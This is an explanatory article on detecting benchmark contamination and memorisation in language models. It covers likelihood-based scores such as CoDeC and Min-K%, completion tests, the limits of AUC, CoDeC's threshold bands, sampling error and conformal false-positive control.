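# Absolute thresholds and reference-based comparisons for flagging memorisation in model evaluations

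## Background: what a contamination score measures and why it needs a decision rule

A contamination score is a number computed for a language model and a set of test questions. It should rise the more the model relies on having memorised those questions. Evaluators use it to decide how far to trust a benchmark result. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and evaluators use the share a model gets right to measure its ability in subjects such as mathematics, law or programming. This share measures ability only if the questions are new to the model. Developers train language models on up to trillions of words, much of it collected from the web, and most popular benchmarks are on the web too. Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data.

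### How a test question leaks

One problem in MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, asks for how many whole numbers n above 1 the number 2<sup>24</sup> is a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, because n has to divide 24, and 24 has seven divisors larger than 1. A model can work this out, but it may instead have memorised the answer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub hold benchmark problems next to their official solutions. They gave the first 40% of this question, which breaks off at "n > 1 is", to Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model produced the rest word for word, followed by a correct solution. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, given the same opening, continued with a different question about divisors and answered that one.

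Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list other routes besides scraped repositories: blog posts and teaching materials that work through a problem, question-and-answer collections that developers use in later stages of training, and deliberate inclusion by people who want a better place on a leaderboard. The leaked text doesn't have to be an exact copy. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, distinguishes four forms: a word-for-word copy, a paraphrase, the item's source document without the question, and an online discussion of the benchmark. Each inflates results by a different mechanism and to a different degree.

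### Token probabilities

Most contamination scores start from the probabilities that a model assigns to text. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, set out the standard account, in which the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

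$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A token with probability 0.9 contributes about −0.1 and a token with probability 0.01 about −4.6, so a few improbable tokens can dominate the total. The loss is the average log probability per token with its sign reversed, and training adjusts the model to lower the loss on the training texts. In the example, a model that had not been trained on the question would be unlikely to give the exponent 24 a much higher probability than 12 or 30, so a very high probability for 24 would be suspicious.

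A low loss would only be suspicious, though, because the text may just be easy to predict. Carlini and colleagues also note that models trained on very large corpora have nearly the same average loss on training texts as on new ones, even though they memorise particular passages.

### The main kinds of score

The most direct check is to search the training corpus for the benchmark. Software cuts each test item into runs of n consecutive words or tokens, called n-grams, and counts how many of them also occur in the corpus. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared n-gram lengths of 8, 10, 13 and 20 and found that, for almost every model and benchmark, lengths above 8 missed items that raised the model's results. Overlap checks also miss paraphrases, and they require access to the corpus, which most developers do not release.

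Likelihood scores don't require the training corpus, but they do require the model's token probabilities, which researchers call grey-box access. The simplest score is the loss. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced Min-K% in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. It averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens in a text, the bottom 20% in their experiments, on the hypothesis that an unseen text usually contains a few very improbable tokens and a seen text contains fewer. The zlib ratio, which goes back to Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, adjusts the model's score by how much the compression program zlib can shrink the text, so that repetitive text is not mistaken for memorised text. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) proposed CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. It also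 uses token probabilities, and is the percentage of a dataset's items that a model predicts less confidently after being shown another item from the same dataset.

In a completion test, the evaluator gives the model the first part of an item and checks whether it reproduces the rest. This needs only black-box access, meaning the evaluator can send text to the model and read its output. Wu and colleagues ran this kind of test on the 2<sup>24</sup> problem. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them exactly, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model completed any problems from the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark.

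A last family of methods ignores the wording of the items and compares results. Scale AI wrote GSM1K, a new set of school mathematics problems matched in style and difficulty to the older benchmark GSM8K, and looked for models that did worse on the new set. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), reports that some leading models performed about equally on both, while certain versions of Phi and Mistral dropped more. ConStat, another method in this family, tests statistically whether a model's benchmark results are out of line with its results on reference tests. Black-box access is enough here too, but the evaluator must also have a comparison test and be able to defend the claim that it is equally hard.

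The scores an evaluator can use often depend on their access to the model. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncovering the Tells* that companies serve their most advanced models through interfaces that expose little or no information about token probabilities, which limits likelihood scores mostly to models with public weights. Ulurmak and Kurban sensibly conclude that "no contamination detected" applies only to one method with one level of access, and does not certify that the corpus is clean.

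### Three questions for one number

An evaluator might want to know whether the 2<sup>24</sup> problem was in the training data. They might also be concerned about memorisation, meaning that the model relies on stored patterns from particular training data instead of general ability. A third possible concern is inflation, the part of the MATH-500 result that comes from memorisation and would not carry over to new, equally hard problems. People often use one score to answer all three questions, but the answers can differ.

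Presence need not bring inflation. Braun cites work by Magar and Schwartz showing that a model can store a test item without the stored item changing its answer. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured the effect directly. He built 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers, whose right answer could not be worked out from the task. For each task he then compared a version of the model trained on the answer with a version trained without it. Exposure raised accuracy by between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. Every exposed task was in the training data, equally often, yet the inflation varied threefold. (Singh also used different sampling and training-strength settings for each combination, so model and language may not account for the whole spread.)

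Training on rephrased or synthetic data related to a benchmark can produce memorised patterns even when the benchmark itself is not in the corpus. Zawalski and colleagues therefore warn that a high CoDeC score does not prove that the dataset was in the corpus.

Contamination scores can differ widely depending on what they measure. Reddy and Karmakar ran two checks on the same 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. A web search for overlapping text that also contained the right answer flagged 13.8% of them. A probe that hid a wrong answer option or a word of the question, and checked whether the model could restore it, flagged 72.5% on average across six models. The search bears on whether the questions were available for training, and the probe on whether models have stored them. Neither measures how much contamination inflates scores. The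 72.5% figure may also overstate memorisation, because Reddy and Karmakar compared it with random guessing, and a capable model can often fill a gap from context alone.

### Items, datasets and false alarms

A contamination score can apply to a single question (item-level) or a whole benchmark (dataset-level). The signal from one item is usually weak. Braun reviews evidence that likelihood methods do barely better than chance at telling whether a given text was in a large training corpus, because the model is trained on most texts about once and many have near-duplicates. Pooling the signal across items helps, just as a thousand tosses can reveal a slightly biased coin when one toss cannot. However, a dataset-level score doesn't identify which leaked questions to remove.

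At either level, a flag is a true positive if the model trained on the flagged data and a false positive if it did not. The true-positive rate is the share of seen cases that a rule flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unseen cases that it flags. To measure the false-positive rate, an evaluator needs an unseen control, which is data the model cannot have trained on, usually because it came out after training.

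Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, did this for completion tests, using 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 rounds of AIME, an American mathematics contest. Seven models received the first 60% of each problem, and a completion was flagged if it closely matched the rest, even if not exactly. The highest false-positive rate was 6.7%, or four problems in 60. Requiring an exact match reduced this to zero. But when the models received 80% of the text, even exact matching flagged 8.6% of cases, largely because AIME problems often end with a stock request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess. Similar versions of several 2025 problems had also been online before the contest, so the control was imperfect. On the 2026 problems alone, which are newer than all seven models, the rate was still 6.2%.

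A rule with a low false-positive rate can still produce a large share of wrong flags. Suppose an evaluator checks 200 benchmarks, of which a model has trained on 20, with a rule that catches 90% of seen benchmarks and wrongly flags 5% of unseen ones. The rule produces 18 correct flags and 9 false ones, so a third of the flags are wrong. *ReCaLL* (2024), a paper on detecting training texts, notes that a false positive can do much more harm than a miss, so it reports how many seen texts its method catches when limited to wrongly flagging 1% of unseen ones.

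### What AUC leaves open

Most papers on detection lead with a different figure, the AUC (area under the curve, the curve being the true-positive rate plotted against the false-positive rate at every possible cut-off). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen seen case has a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one, with ties counting half. If S⁺ is the set of scores for seen cases and S⁻ the set for unseen cases, then

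$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{|S^+|\,|S^-|}\sum_{s^+\in S^+}\sum_{s^-\in S^-}\left(\mathbb{1}[s^+>s^-]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s^+=s^-]\right)$$

where the indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In an invented example, three benchmarks that a model trained on score 90, 84 and 70, and three that it did not train on score 56, 40 and 12. The seen benchmark scores higher in all nine pairs of one seen and one unseen benchmark, so the AUC is 1. A cut-off of 60 sorts the six correctly, but a cut-off of 80 misses the benchmark at 70, and a cut-off of 50 wrongly flags the one at 56. The AUC is 1 whichever cut-off the evaluator picks, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If all six scores were halved, the AUC would still be 1, but a cut-off of 60 would flag nothing. If a seventh benchmark, of unknown history,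 scored 63 on the original scale, the AUC would not help the evaluator decide whether to flag it.

AUC can also hide differences between real detectors that matter when choosing a cut-off. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, object that AUC averages over all false-positive rates, including rates above 50% that nobody would accept in practice. Lau and colleagues compared CoDeC with their own black-box method on eleven models with known training data. The AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.961 for CoDeC and 0.952 for their method. But at a false-positive rate of 5%, CoDeC detected 69.8% of the datasets seen in training, while their method detected 89.3%.

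Researchers can compare detectors without choosing a threshold. Shi and colleagues wrote that they did not need to determine one because they reported AUC. When they later asked which copyrighted books OpenAI's GPT-3 had trained on, they needed a threshold, which they set using 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 first published in 2023.

An evaluator with a contamination score can choose between two basic rules for deciding whether to flag a model. An absolute threshold flags a model when its score passes a fixed cut-off, regardless of how other models score. A reference-based comparison flags a model when its score is far from those of other models, called reference models, on the same data.

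## How the CoDeC score is computed and what moves it

Either rule is only as reliable as the score it uses. The CoDeC score is convenient because it always lies between 0% and 100% and doesn't require the model to generate any text. Zawalski and colleagues based it on whether seeing one item from a dataset helps the model predict another.

### From log-probabilities to a percentage

The evaluator takes one item x from the dataset and computes the average log-probability that the model gives to its tokens. They then pick another item c at random from the same dataset, put it in front of x, and compute the average for x again, ignoring the tokens of c. The change in confidence is

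$$\Delta(x)=\frac{1}{T-10}\sum_{t=11}^{T}\log\Pr(x_t\mid c,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\;-\;\frac{1}{T-10}\sum_{t=11}^{T}\log\Pr(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where T is the number of tokens in x. Both sums start at the eleventh token, because the switch from one text to another affects the first few predictions. A positive Δ(x) means that the extra item made the model more confident about x, and a negative one means that it made the model less confident.

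The result depends partly on which c the evaluator happens to draw. Zawalski and colleagues therefore repeat the measurement with five random seeds, so that each x gets five draws, and average the five values of Δ(x). The score for a dataset D of N items is the percentage whose average is negative:

$$S_{\text{CoDeC}}(D)=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\Delta(x_i)<0]$$

Here is an invented dataset of ten items:

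| Item | Average log-probability alone | With another item in front | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.10 | −1.85 | +0.25 |
| 2 | −1.74 | −1.60 | +0.14 |
| 3 | −0.42 | −0.95 | −0.53 |
| 4 | −2.35 | −2.02 | +0.33 |
| 5 | −1.98 | −1.99 | −0.01 |
| 6 | −2.61 | −2.20 | +0.41 |
| 7 | −1.55 | −1.47 | +0.08 |
| 8 | −0.38 | −0.71 | −0.33 |
| 9 | −2.04 | −1.90 | +0.14 |
| 10 | −1.83 | −1.72 | +0.11 |

Items 3, 5 and 8 have a negative Δ, so the score is 30%. Items 3 and 8 look memorised because the model predicts them unusually well alone and much worse with another item in front. Item 5 barely changes, but it counts as much as item 3. Its five draws might have been −0.06, +0.03, −0.04, +0.05 and −0.03, and a slightly different set would have lowered the score to 20%. Because the score ignores the size of each change, evaluators can compare models whose log-probabilities have different scales. However,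 a score of 90% can come from large drops or from tiny ones.

Such accidents matter less in larger datasets. Zawalski and colleagues found that 100 items already give stable scores, and that with 1,000 items the variation due to the random choice of context falls below 1%. If the items are themselves a sample from a larger dataset, that sampling adds a second source of error, which they suggest estimating by treating each item as a yes-or-no trial. For a score of 30%, the usual 95% margin is about 3 points either way with 1,000 items, 9 points with 100, and 16 points with the 30 problems of a single AIME year.

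### Why another example should help or hurt

Zawalski and colleagues explain the idea with the example of a mathematician who has prepared for the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving every past problem. This person has learned some patterns in the problems, such as that every assumption is needed for the solution. A past problem would therefore teach them little, though it would teach a newcomer a lot. Similarly, one example from an unseen dataset gives a model new information about the dataset's vocabulary, style and format.

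This explains low scores on unseen data, but not very high scores on memorised data. If the extra item only lacked new information, Δ would be close to zero, its sign would be close to random, and the score would be near 50%. For a score near 100%, the added context must consistently worsen the model's predictions. The proposed reason is that memorised text in the context interferes with the word sequences the model has stored for the target item.

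There is good evidence that informative context lowers the score. In one experiment, when researchers replaced the random context with the most similar item in the same dataset, the score for MMLU, which the model had not trained on, fell from 37.2% to 0.5%. The score for text from the Pile, a public training corpus that the model had trained on, fell from 83.7% to 52.8%. The more helpful context raised the model's confidence on both datasets, and the gap between their scores stayed about as wide.

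Experiments also show that added context can lower a model's confidence on training data. Pythia 1.4B, an open model trained on the Pile, became less confident about nearly every token of a physics abstract on trapping ultracold atoms when an abstract on a trapped ion came before it, even though the two texts share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Average confidence also fell across all the sampled arXiv and Wikipedia texts, but rose on two unseen benchmarks.

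It is less certain that interference with memory causes the decline. Zawalski and colleagues looked at which earlier tokens a smaller Pythia model relied on for three GSM8K problems, before and after training it on GSM8K. After training, the model relied on a few tokens within the current problem and almost ignored the preceding problems. This fits the idea that context stops being useful better than the idea that it does damage. They suggest that the small remaining influence of the context lowers confidence slightly, which would be enough to change the sign of Δ, but three problems are weak evidence for that.

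The researchers offer two further explanations. The first is that adding context works like a small amount of extra training. In a direct comparison at a moderate learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), the confidence curves for extra training and extra context nearly overlapped. Confidence rose on GSM8K, while on the Pile it dropped at first. The second is that a model's memorised texts sit in narrow valleys of the loss, so any disturbance makes its predictions worse. The training comparison is compatible with this, but the researchers did not measure the valleys' shape, so it remains a conjecture.

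### Tests on models with known training data

The main validation used thirteen models of 410 million to 56 billion parameters, all with public training data. For each model, Zawalski and colleagues compared parts of its training corpus with material that appeared after the corpus. The unseen material included newer benchmarks, three books that Project Gutenberg added after April 2025, news articles, and private documents such as a meeting transcript and an office chat log. They took 1,000 samples from each dataset, cutting continuous texts into 600-character pieces.

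Across all models, CoDeC's dataset-level AUC was 99.9%, compared with 89.6% for the zlib ratio, 78.5% for Min-K% and 75.7% for plain loss. CoDeC's AUC was 100% on twelve of the thirteen models.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a chosen dataset, lets researchers control the model's exposure to that dataset. The team fine-tuned Pythia, GPT-Neo, OLMo and Qwen3 models on ten datasets, one at a time, and the score rose above 90% each time. It also rose clearly when they mixed a benchmark into a larger body of Pile text, which is closer to how contamination usually happens.

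The same experiments show that the score also responds to text related to the training data. After fine-tuning on some MMLU questions, Pythia 1.4B had high CoDeC scores on unseen MMLU questions, even when the researchers cut them to a quarter of their length. Scores on other question-and-answer benchmarks rose a little, and scores on Gutenberg books did not rise. CoDeC can also detect paraphrases of the training text. Training on versions of MMLU, GSM8K, arXiv and Wikipedia texts rephrased by a GPT model raised the scores of the originals, and training on the originals raised the scores of the rephrased versions.

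OLMo 7B's published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, support the same conclusion. Before training, all datasets scored about 50%, as expected if the sign of Δ is random. Within the first 1,000 steps nearly all the scores dropped, because the model had learned to use context but had memorised almost nothing. Between 1,000 and 10,000 steps the scores of the training datasets rose sharply, then stayed roughly level until training ended at 477,000 steps. At 10,000 steps training was only about 2% complete. The model could not yet have seen most of the sampled texts, unless they happened to come early, but the scores were already close to final. The model must have become familiar with the kind of text, such as encyclopedia articles or scientific papers, before it saw the particular samples.

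This matters for the AUC of 99.9% because much of the seen material in that test was general web text, papers and code, while much of the unseen material was benchmark questions, so the two groups differed in more than exposure. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) removed most of that difference by comparing training and held-out portions of the same Pile sources. For Pythia 6.9B, web text scored 86% on both portions, and proceedings of the European Parliament scored 97% on the training portion and 98% on the held-out one. The paper still reproduced the broad gap between training corpora and benchmarks, and concluded that CoDeC is a coarse indicator that cannot certify a particular split.

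A further test by Zawalski and colleagues also holds the type of data roughly constant. They scored six models on mathematics competition problems from different years and compared the years before and after each model's training cut-off. The median score was lower for the later years in all six models, by 5 to 15 points, but these differences are small compared with the gaps in the main validation.

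### Unrelated items, labels and repetition

The score depends on whether one item helps to predict another, so it also depends on how the items relate to each other. When a dataset covers many unrelated subjects, a random item may add noise instead of useful context. Zawalski and colleagues tested a model that had not trained on MMLU. When they took the context from the Pile instead of MMLU, the share of questions with a negative Δ rose from 37.2% to 84.7%. The 84.7% figure is not a valid CoDeC score, because the context came from a different dataset, but it shows that irrelevant context can lower a model's confidence as reliably as memorisation does.

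Within a single dataset the effect is weaker. The researchers built a mixture from GSM8K, an instruction-following benchmark, a computer's system log and a meeting transcript. Each part scored below 20% alone, and the mixture scored between 37% and 57%. They also built datasets with the opposite fault, in which the context helps too much:

| Artificial dataset | Pythia 1.4B | RWKV-4 430M | OLMo 1B | Qwen3 1.7B |
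|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training text, repeated | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One unseen text, repeated | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random sequences of words | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixture of unrelated sources | 41% | 55% | 37% | 57% |

If every item is the same text, the context contains the text being scored, and the model becomes more confident whether or not it trained on that text. Random words similarly score 0%, because one string of random words is a strong hint that another will follow. Ordinary duplication distorts the score far less. In a test on Wikipedia text with Pythia 1.4B, a dataset of eight distinct texts, each repeated sixteen times, scored about the same as a varied one.

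Real benchmarks are rarely as extreme as these. MMLU covers many unrelated subjects, and its scores usually stay below 50%. The team also measured how varied each dataset was and found some correlation with its score, but not enough to explain the differences between datasets. Some unseen datasets score as high as 60% because they resemble the training data. For models trained on the Pile, which contains many books and web pages, Amazon reviews, news articles and an old travel memoir had some of the highest scores. An evaluator can reduce the effect of mixed subjects in a benchmark by choosing similar items as context or by scoring unrelated parts separately.

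Adding labels to the items usually lowers the score. If the evaluator puts "Question:" and "Answer:" around each item and the model never saw those labels in training, the context item shows the model where they go, which makes them easier to predict in the target. The labels may also break up a sequence that the model had memorised. Skipping the first ten tokens removes a short label at the start of an item but not one in the middle. Zawalski and colleagues advise evaluators to score only text that would have appeared in training, which is usually the bare question. Evaluators can leave out doubtful parts with little harm, because the score remains reliable on cropped items.

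The choice of text can change the CoDeC score greatly. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had a CoDeC score of 80% on the problems in MATH-500 and 26% on their solutions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% and 14%. A single CoDeC score for MATH-500 is therefore hard to interpret unless the report says which part was scored.

### GSM8K's training and test splits

GSM8K comes in two parts, a training split for developers to use freely and a test split for evaluation. Both consist of short school mathematics problems in the same style, so differences in subject or format can hardly explain a large gap between their scores. According to Zawalski and colleagues, Alibaba's technical report for Qwen2.5 states that the company deliberately trained on the first split and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the second. The CoDeC scores agree with that account:

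| Model | GSM8K training split | GSM8K test split |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45% | 11% |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 75% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 19% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 1% | 0% |

This is the best evidence that CoDeC can separate particular questions from others of the same kind. The gap is more than 70 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 models and remains wide for the larger ones, although they score lower on both splits. NVIDIA's released version of CoDeC allows the same comparison on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, with one task for each split.

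However, CoDeC does not reliably separate training data from unseen data. Zarzecki and colleagues ran it on OLMo 2, whose developers also included GSM8K's training split late in training. The split scored 86% for the 1B model, 56% for the 7B model and 17% for the 13B model. The last score is below the 27% that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored on questions it had apparently not trained on. Across the OLMo 2 tests, the splits used in training did not score higher than the held-out splits.

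It is also unclear why Qwen2.5's familiarity with GSM8K did not extend to the test split, when fine-tuning Pythia on MMLU raised the scores of unseen MMLU questions. One possibility, which neither team tested, is that a model fine-tuned on a single dataset learns the style of that dataset, while a model that sees a few thousand problems within a vast corpus learns mainly those problems.

A large gap between the splits is therefore much more informative than a small one. Most other model families have similar scores on the two splits, and Zawalski and colleagues infer that their developers, if they used the training split at all, did little to remove overlaps with the test split. But Llama 3.1 8B's scores of 20% and 19% would be just as close if Meta had trained on neither split.

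## Setting an absolute threshold

An absolute threshold applies the same cut-off to every model. One way to set it is to score some data that models have trained on and some that they haven't, and put the cut-off in the gap between the two groups. Shi and colleagues did this with their hundred books. Another is to decide how many false alarms are tolerable and calculate the cut-off from the scores of unseen data. (Evaluators also use round figures, such as 0.75 on the text-overlap measure ROUGE-L, and cut-offs chosen by how much the flagged items raise a model's results.)

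### CoDeC's three bands

Zawalski and colleagues took CoDeC's thresholds from the scores in their own experiments. Nearly all the datasets that the models had trained on scored above 80%, and nearly all the unseen ones scored below 60%. This gave three bands:

| CoDeC score | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Above 80% | Strong evidence of contamination |
| 60–80% | Ambiguous: part of the dataset may have leaked, or the model may have trained on related text |
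| Below 60% | No evidence of contamination |

Most scores were far from the boundaries, with heavily contaminated datasets clustered near 100% and most unseen ones below 20%, so almost any cut-off between 60% and 80% would have sorted the datasets about equally well. The same bands are meant to work for every model.

The team chose the bands after seeing the scores and didn't test them on fresh datasets, which is a weakness. The AUC of 99.9% can't make up for this, because AUC doesn't depend on any cut-off. Choosing a threshold on the test data usually makes a rule look better than it is. That risk is modest here, since the gap was wide and Zawalski and colleagues state that they reported every evaluation they ran. The more important question is whether their datasets resemble the benchmarks an evaluator would want to check.

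Models trained on the Pile had only about two dozen unseen datasets, fourteen of them benchmarks. Testing more models adds little evidence, because the models shared most of these datasets. Even if none of the two dozen scored above 80%, the true false-positive rate for similar datasets could be as high as 12%, because a rule that wrongly flags 12% of them would have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of 24.

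The known positives are less like leaked benchmarks. Most were parts of large training corpora, where a model trains on enough texts of each kind to learn the style thoroughly, even if each text appears only once. The others were datasets the team had used to fine-tune a model. A typical leak might instead be a few hundred questions that appear once or twice among trillions of words.

### Leaks that the bands can miss

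GSM8K's training split offers a more realistic test, because the developers of Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 included it in much larger training mixes. Between them, Zawalski et al. and Zarzecki et al. scored eight of these models on it. Three scored above 80%, two fell in the ambiguous band, and three scored below 60%. Those last three would be classed as showing no evidence of contamination, even though their developers had deliberately trained them on the questions.

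Zawalski and colleagues would reply that CoDeC measures reliance on memory, and that larger models rely on it less. The low scores may therefore reflect memorisation accurately. But if so, a score in the lowest band doesn't show that the questions were absent from the training data.

It is also unclear whether 80% is a sensible cut-off for very large models. The largest model in the main validation had 56 billion parameters. Llama-Nemotron-Ultra, with 253 billion, scored no higher than 22% on any benchmark in the team's wider survey. It may have memorised very little, or leaked benchmarks may not produce high scores in models of that size. Qwen2.5-72B, also larger than any model in the main validation, was one of the three that scored below 60% on GSM8K's training split.

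Partial leaks create a further problem. Suppose that context lowers a model's confidence on 95% of leaked items and 20% of the rest. If a share f of the benchmark has leaked, the expected score is

$$S = 95f + 20(1-f) = 20 + 75f$$

The score is 39% with a quarter of the items leaked and 58% with half leaked, both in the "no evidence" band. It reaches 80% only when four-fifths of the benchmark has leaked. These percentages are invented. A real score could be higher, because training on some questions can raise the scores of similar unseen ones, or lower, if the model saw each leaked question only once. Zawalski and colleagues did not derive the bands from partial leaks.

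### High scores without the test data

Zarzecki and colleagues used the bands as a decision rule, counting scores above 80% as detections. They tested Pythia models of four sizes on the training and held-out portions of four sources in the Pile. All 32 scores were above 80%, so the 16 from held-out text counted as detections along with the 16 from training text. The held-out detections are errors if the evaluator wants to know which texts the model trained on, but not if the evaluator wants to know whether it has learned this kind of text very well.

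Some high scores have nothing to do with familiarity. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scores above 99% on every dataset. Zawalski and colleagues found that heavy training for chat and reasoning had impaired its ability to continue ordinary text. The model repeatedly predicts that the passage will end and dialogue will begin, so its confidence drops even when the context is a copy of the text being scored. An evaluator can detect this fault by scoring a dataset that consists of one repeated text, on which a normal model should score 0%.

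Llama 3.1 8B is a less extreme case. It scores 62% on AIME 2025, which is higher than the scores on nearly all the unseen datasets in the validation. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents that uses the same 30 problems, gives the dates of the contest's two rounds as 6 and 12 February 2025. Meta released the model in July 2024, so it can't have trained on the contest itself. The 80% threshold correctly leaves this score unflagged, but a 60% threshold would wrongly flag it.

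One possible explanation is that similar problems were already online. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new mathematics competitions, lists older forum questions that may resemble six of the 30 problems. A score of 62% means that the model lost confidence on 18 or 19 problems. Even if these included all six, the model still lost confidence on at least 12 of the other 24, a score of at least 50%. Older versions of the problems can therefore explain only part of the result.

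The model might also have learned the style of AIME problems from earlier years, as it scored 41% on AIME 2024. But Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta made by training the same model further, scored 41% on AIME 2025, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 13%. The difference between the two 8B versions is only about six problems, so chance could explain much of it.

### Sampling error

In the survey of more than 40 models, only two scores on a benchmark's test questions were above 80%. Devstral-Small, a coding model from Mistral, scored 82% on AIME 2025, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 84% on AIME 2024. Zawalski and colleagues describe both scores as approaching their threshold, although both are above it. The version of Devstral-Small tested dates from July 2025, five months after the contest, so it could have trained on the problems.

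The looser description is fair once sampling error comes in. Zawalski and colleagues don't publish intervals for these scores, so the figures below are a new calculation, with each item treated as a yes-or-no trial. A standard method is the Wilson interval, which remains reasonable for small samples and for percentages near 0 or 100. If p is the observed share and n the number of items, the 95% interval is

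$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

For a score of 82%, the interval depends heavily on the size of the dataset:

| Number of items | 95% interval for a score of 82% |
|---|---|
| 30 | 65–92% |
| 100 | 73–88% |
| 500 | 78–85% |
| 1,000 | 79.5–84.3% |

With 30 problems, the data are compatible with a score in the middle of the ambiguous band and with one far above the threshold. Even 1,000 items would not quite put the whole interval above 80%. For Llama 3.1 8B's 62%, the interval is 44–77%, so that score might belong in the lowest band. (With 30 problems, 24 would give 80% and 25 would give 83%, so the published 82% suggests that one problem dropped out of the count. The interval for 24 out of 29 is also 65–92%.)

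The bands are too fine for a 30-problem test. If the model loses confidence on any number of problems from 13 to 28, the interval crosses at least one boundary. Only a count of 29 or 30 would put the whole interval above 80%, and only a count of 12 or fewer would put it all below 60%.

These intervals treat the 30 problems as a sample from a larger supply of similar ones. The score has no sampling error for an evaluator who cares only about these 30, but using a threshold relies on the more general claim that scores above it usually come from contaminated datasets. Zawalski and colleagues based that claim on samples of 1,000 items, and a 30-item score can fall on the wrong side of the threshold much more easily.

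Repeating the measurement with more random seeds doesn't solve this. Averaging over five seeds makes it clearer whether context helps or hurts on each of the 30 problems, but it adds no information about other problems. Treating the 150 measurements as independent would make Devstral-Small's interval misleadingly narrow, at 75–87%.

More problems of the same kind would help, but new competitions are small. The February 2026 round of the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament yields 33 usable problems, according to *USA*. Older contests could enlarge the sample, but a model is more likely to have trained on them, so the pooled score would no longer measure performance on the new test.

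### Choosing the false-positive rate first

The alternative is to start with the error rate. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, developed a test of this kind for claims that a model has memorised a passage. They give the model the 50 tokens before a passage and calculate the probability that it would produce the next 10 or 50 tokens exactly. To find out how high that probability must be, they also calculate it for matched controls, which are passages of the same length, format and source that the model cannot have seen.

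The method is called conformal testing, and it uses only the rank of a score. Suppose there are N controls, W₁ to W<sub>N</sub>. The p-value of a candidate passage s is

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\left|\{i:\text{score}(W_i)\ge \text{score}(s)\}\right|}{N+1}$$

which is small when almost no control scores as high as the candidate. The evaluator chooses a tolerated false-positive rate α and claims memorisation if the p-value is no higher than α. This amounts to a cut-off at the Kth-highest control score, where

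$$K=\lfloor\alpha(N+1)\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. The candidate has to score strictly above the cut-off, so a tie doesn't count.

With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, K is 5, so the fifth-highest control score becomes the cut-off. If the candidate is an unseen passage of the same kind as the controls, it is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking, whatever the distribution of the scores. Its chance of landing in the top five, and so being wrongly flagged, is 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. Ties can only lower this probability.

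The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. The lowest false-positive rate that 5,000 controls can support is 1/5,001, or about 0.02%, with the cut-off at the highest control score. If an evaluator sets a lower rate, K = 0 and the test can never flag anything.

### Passage length and contaminated controls

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the model's training cut-off in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. At the 0.1% target, the threshold was a probability of 0.95 for 10-token continuations and 0.0000089 for 50-token ones.

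Many 10-token continuations are easy to guess because they complete a stock phrase or repeat a name. Some controls therefore have probabilities near 1, and a passage stands out from them only if its continuation is almost certain. Over 50 tokens, a few surprising words are enough to make the probability tiny. The scoring method allows only the model's 40 highest-ranked tokens at each position, and about 90% of the 50-token controls scored exactly zero because they contained at least one token outside that set. Even a probability of about one in 100,000 was therefore exceptional at that length.

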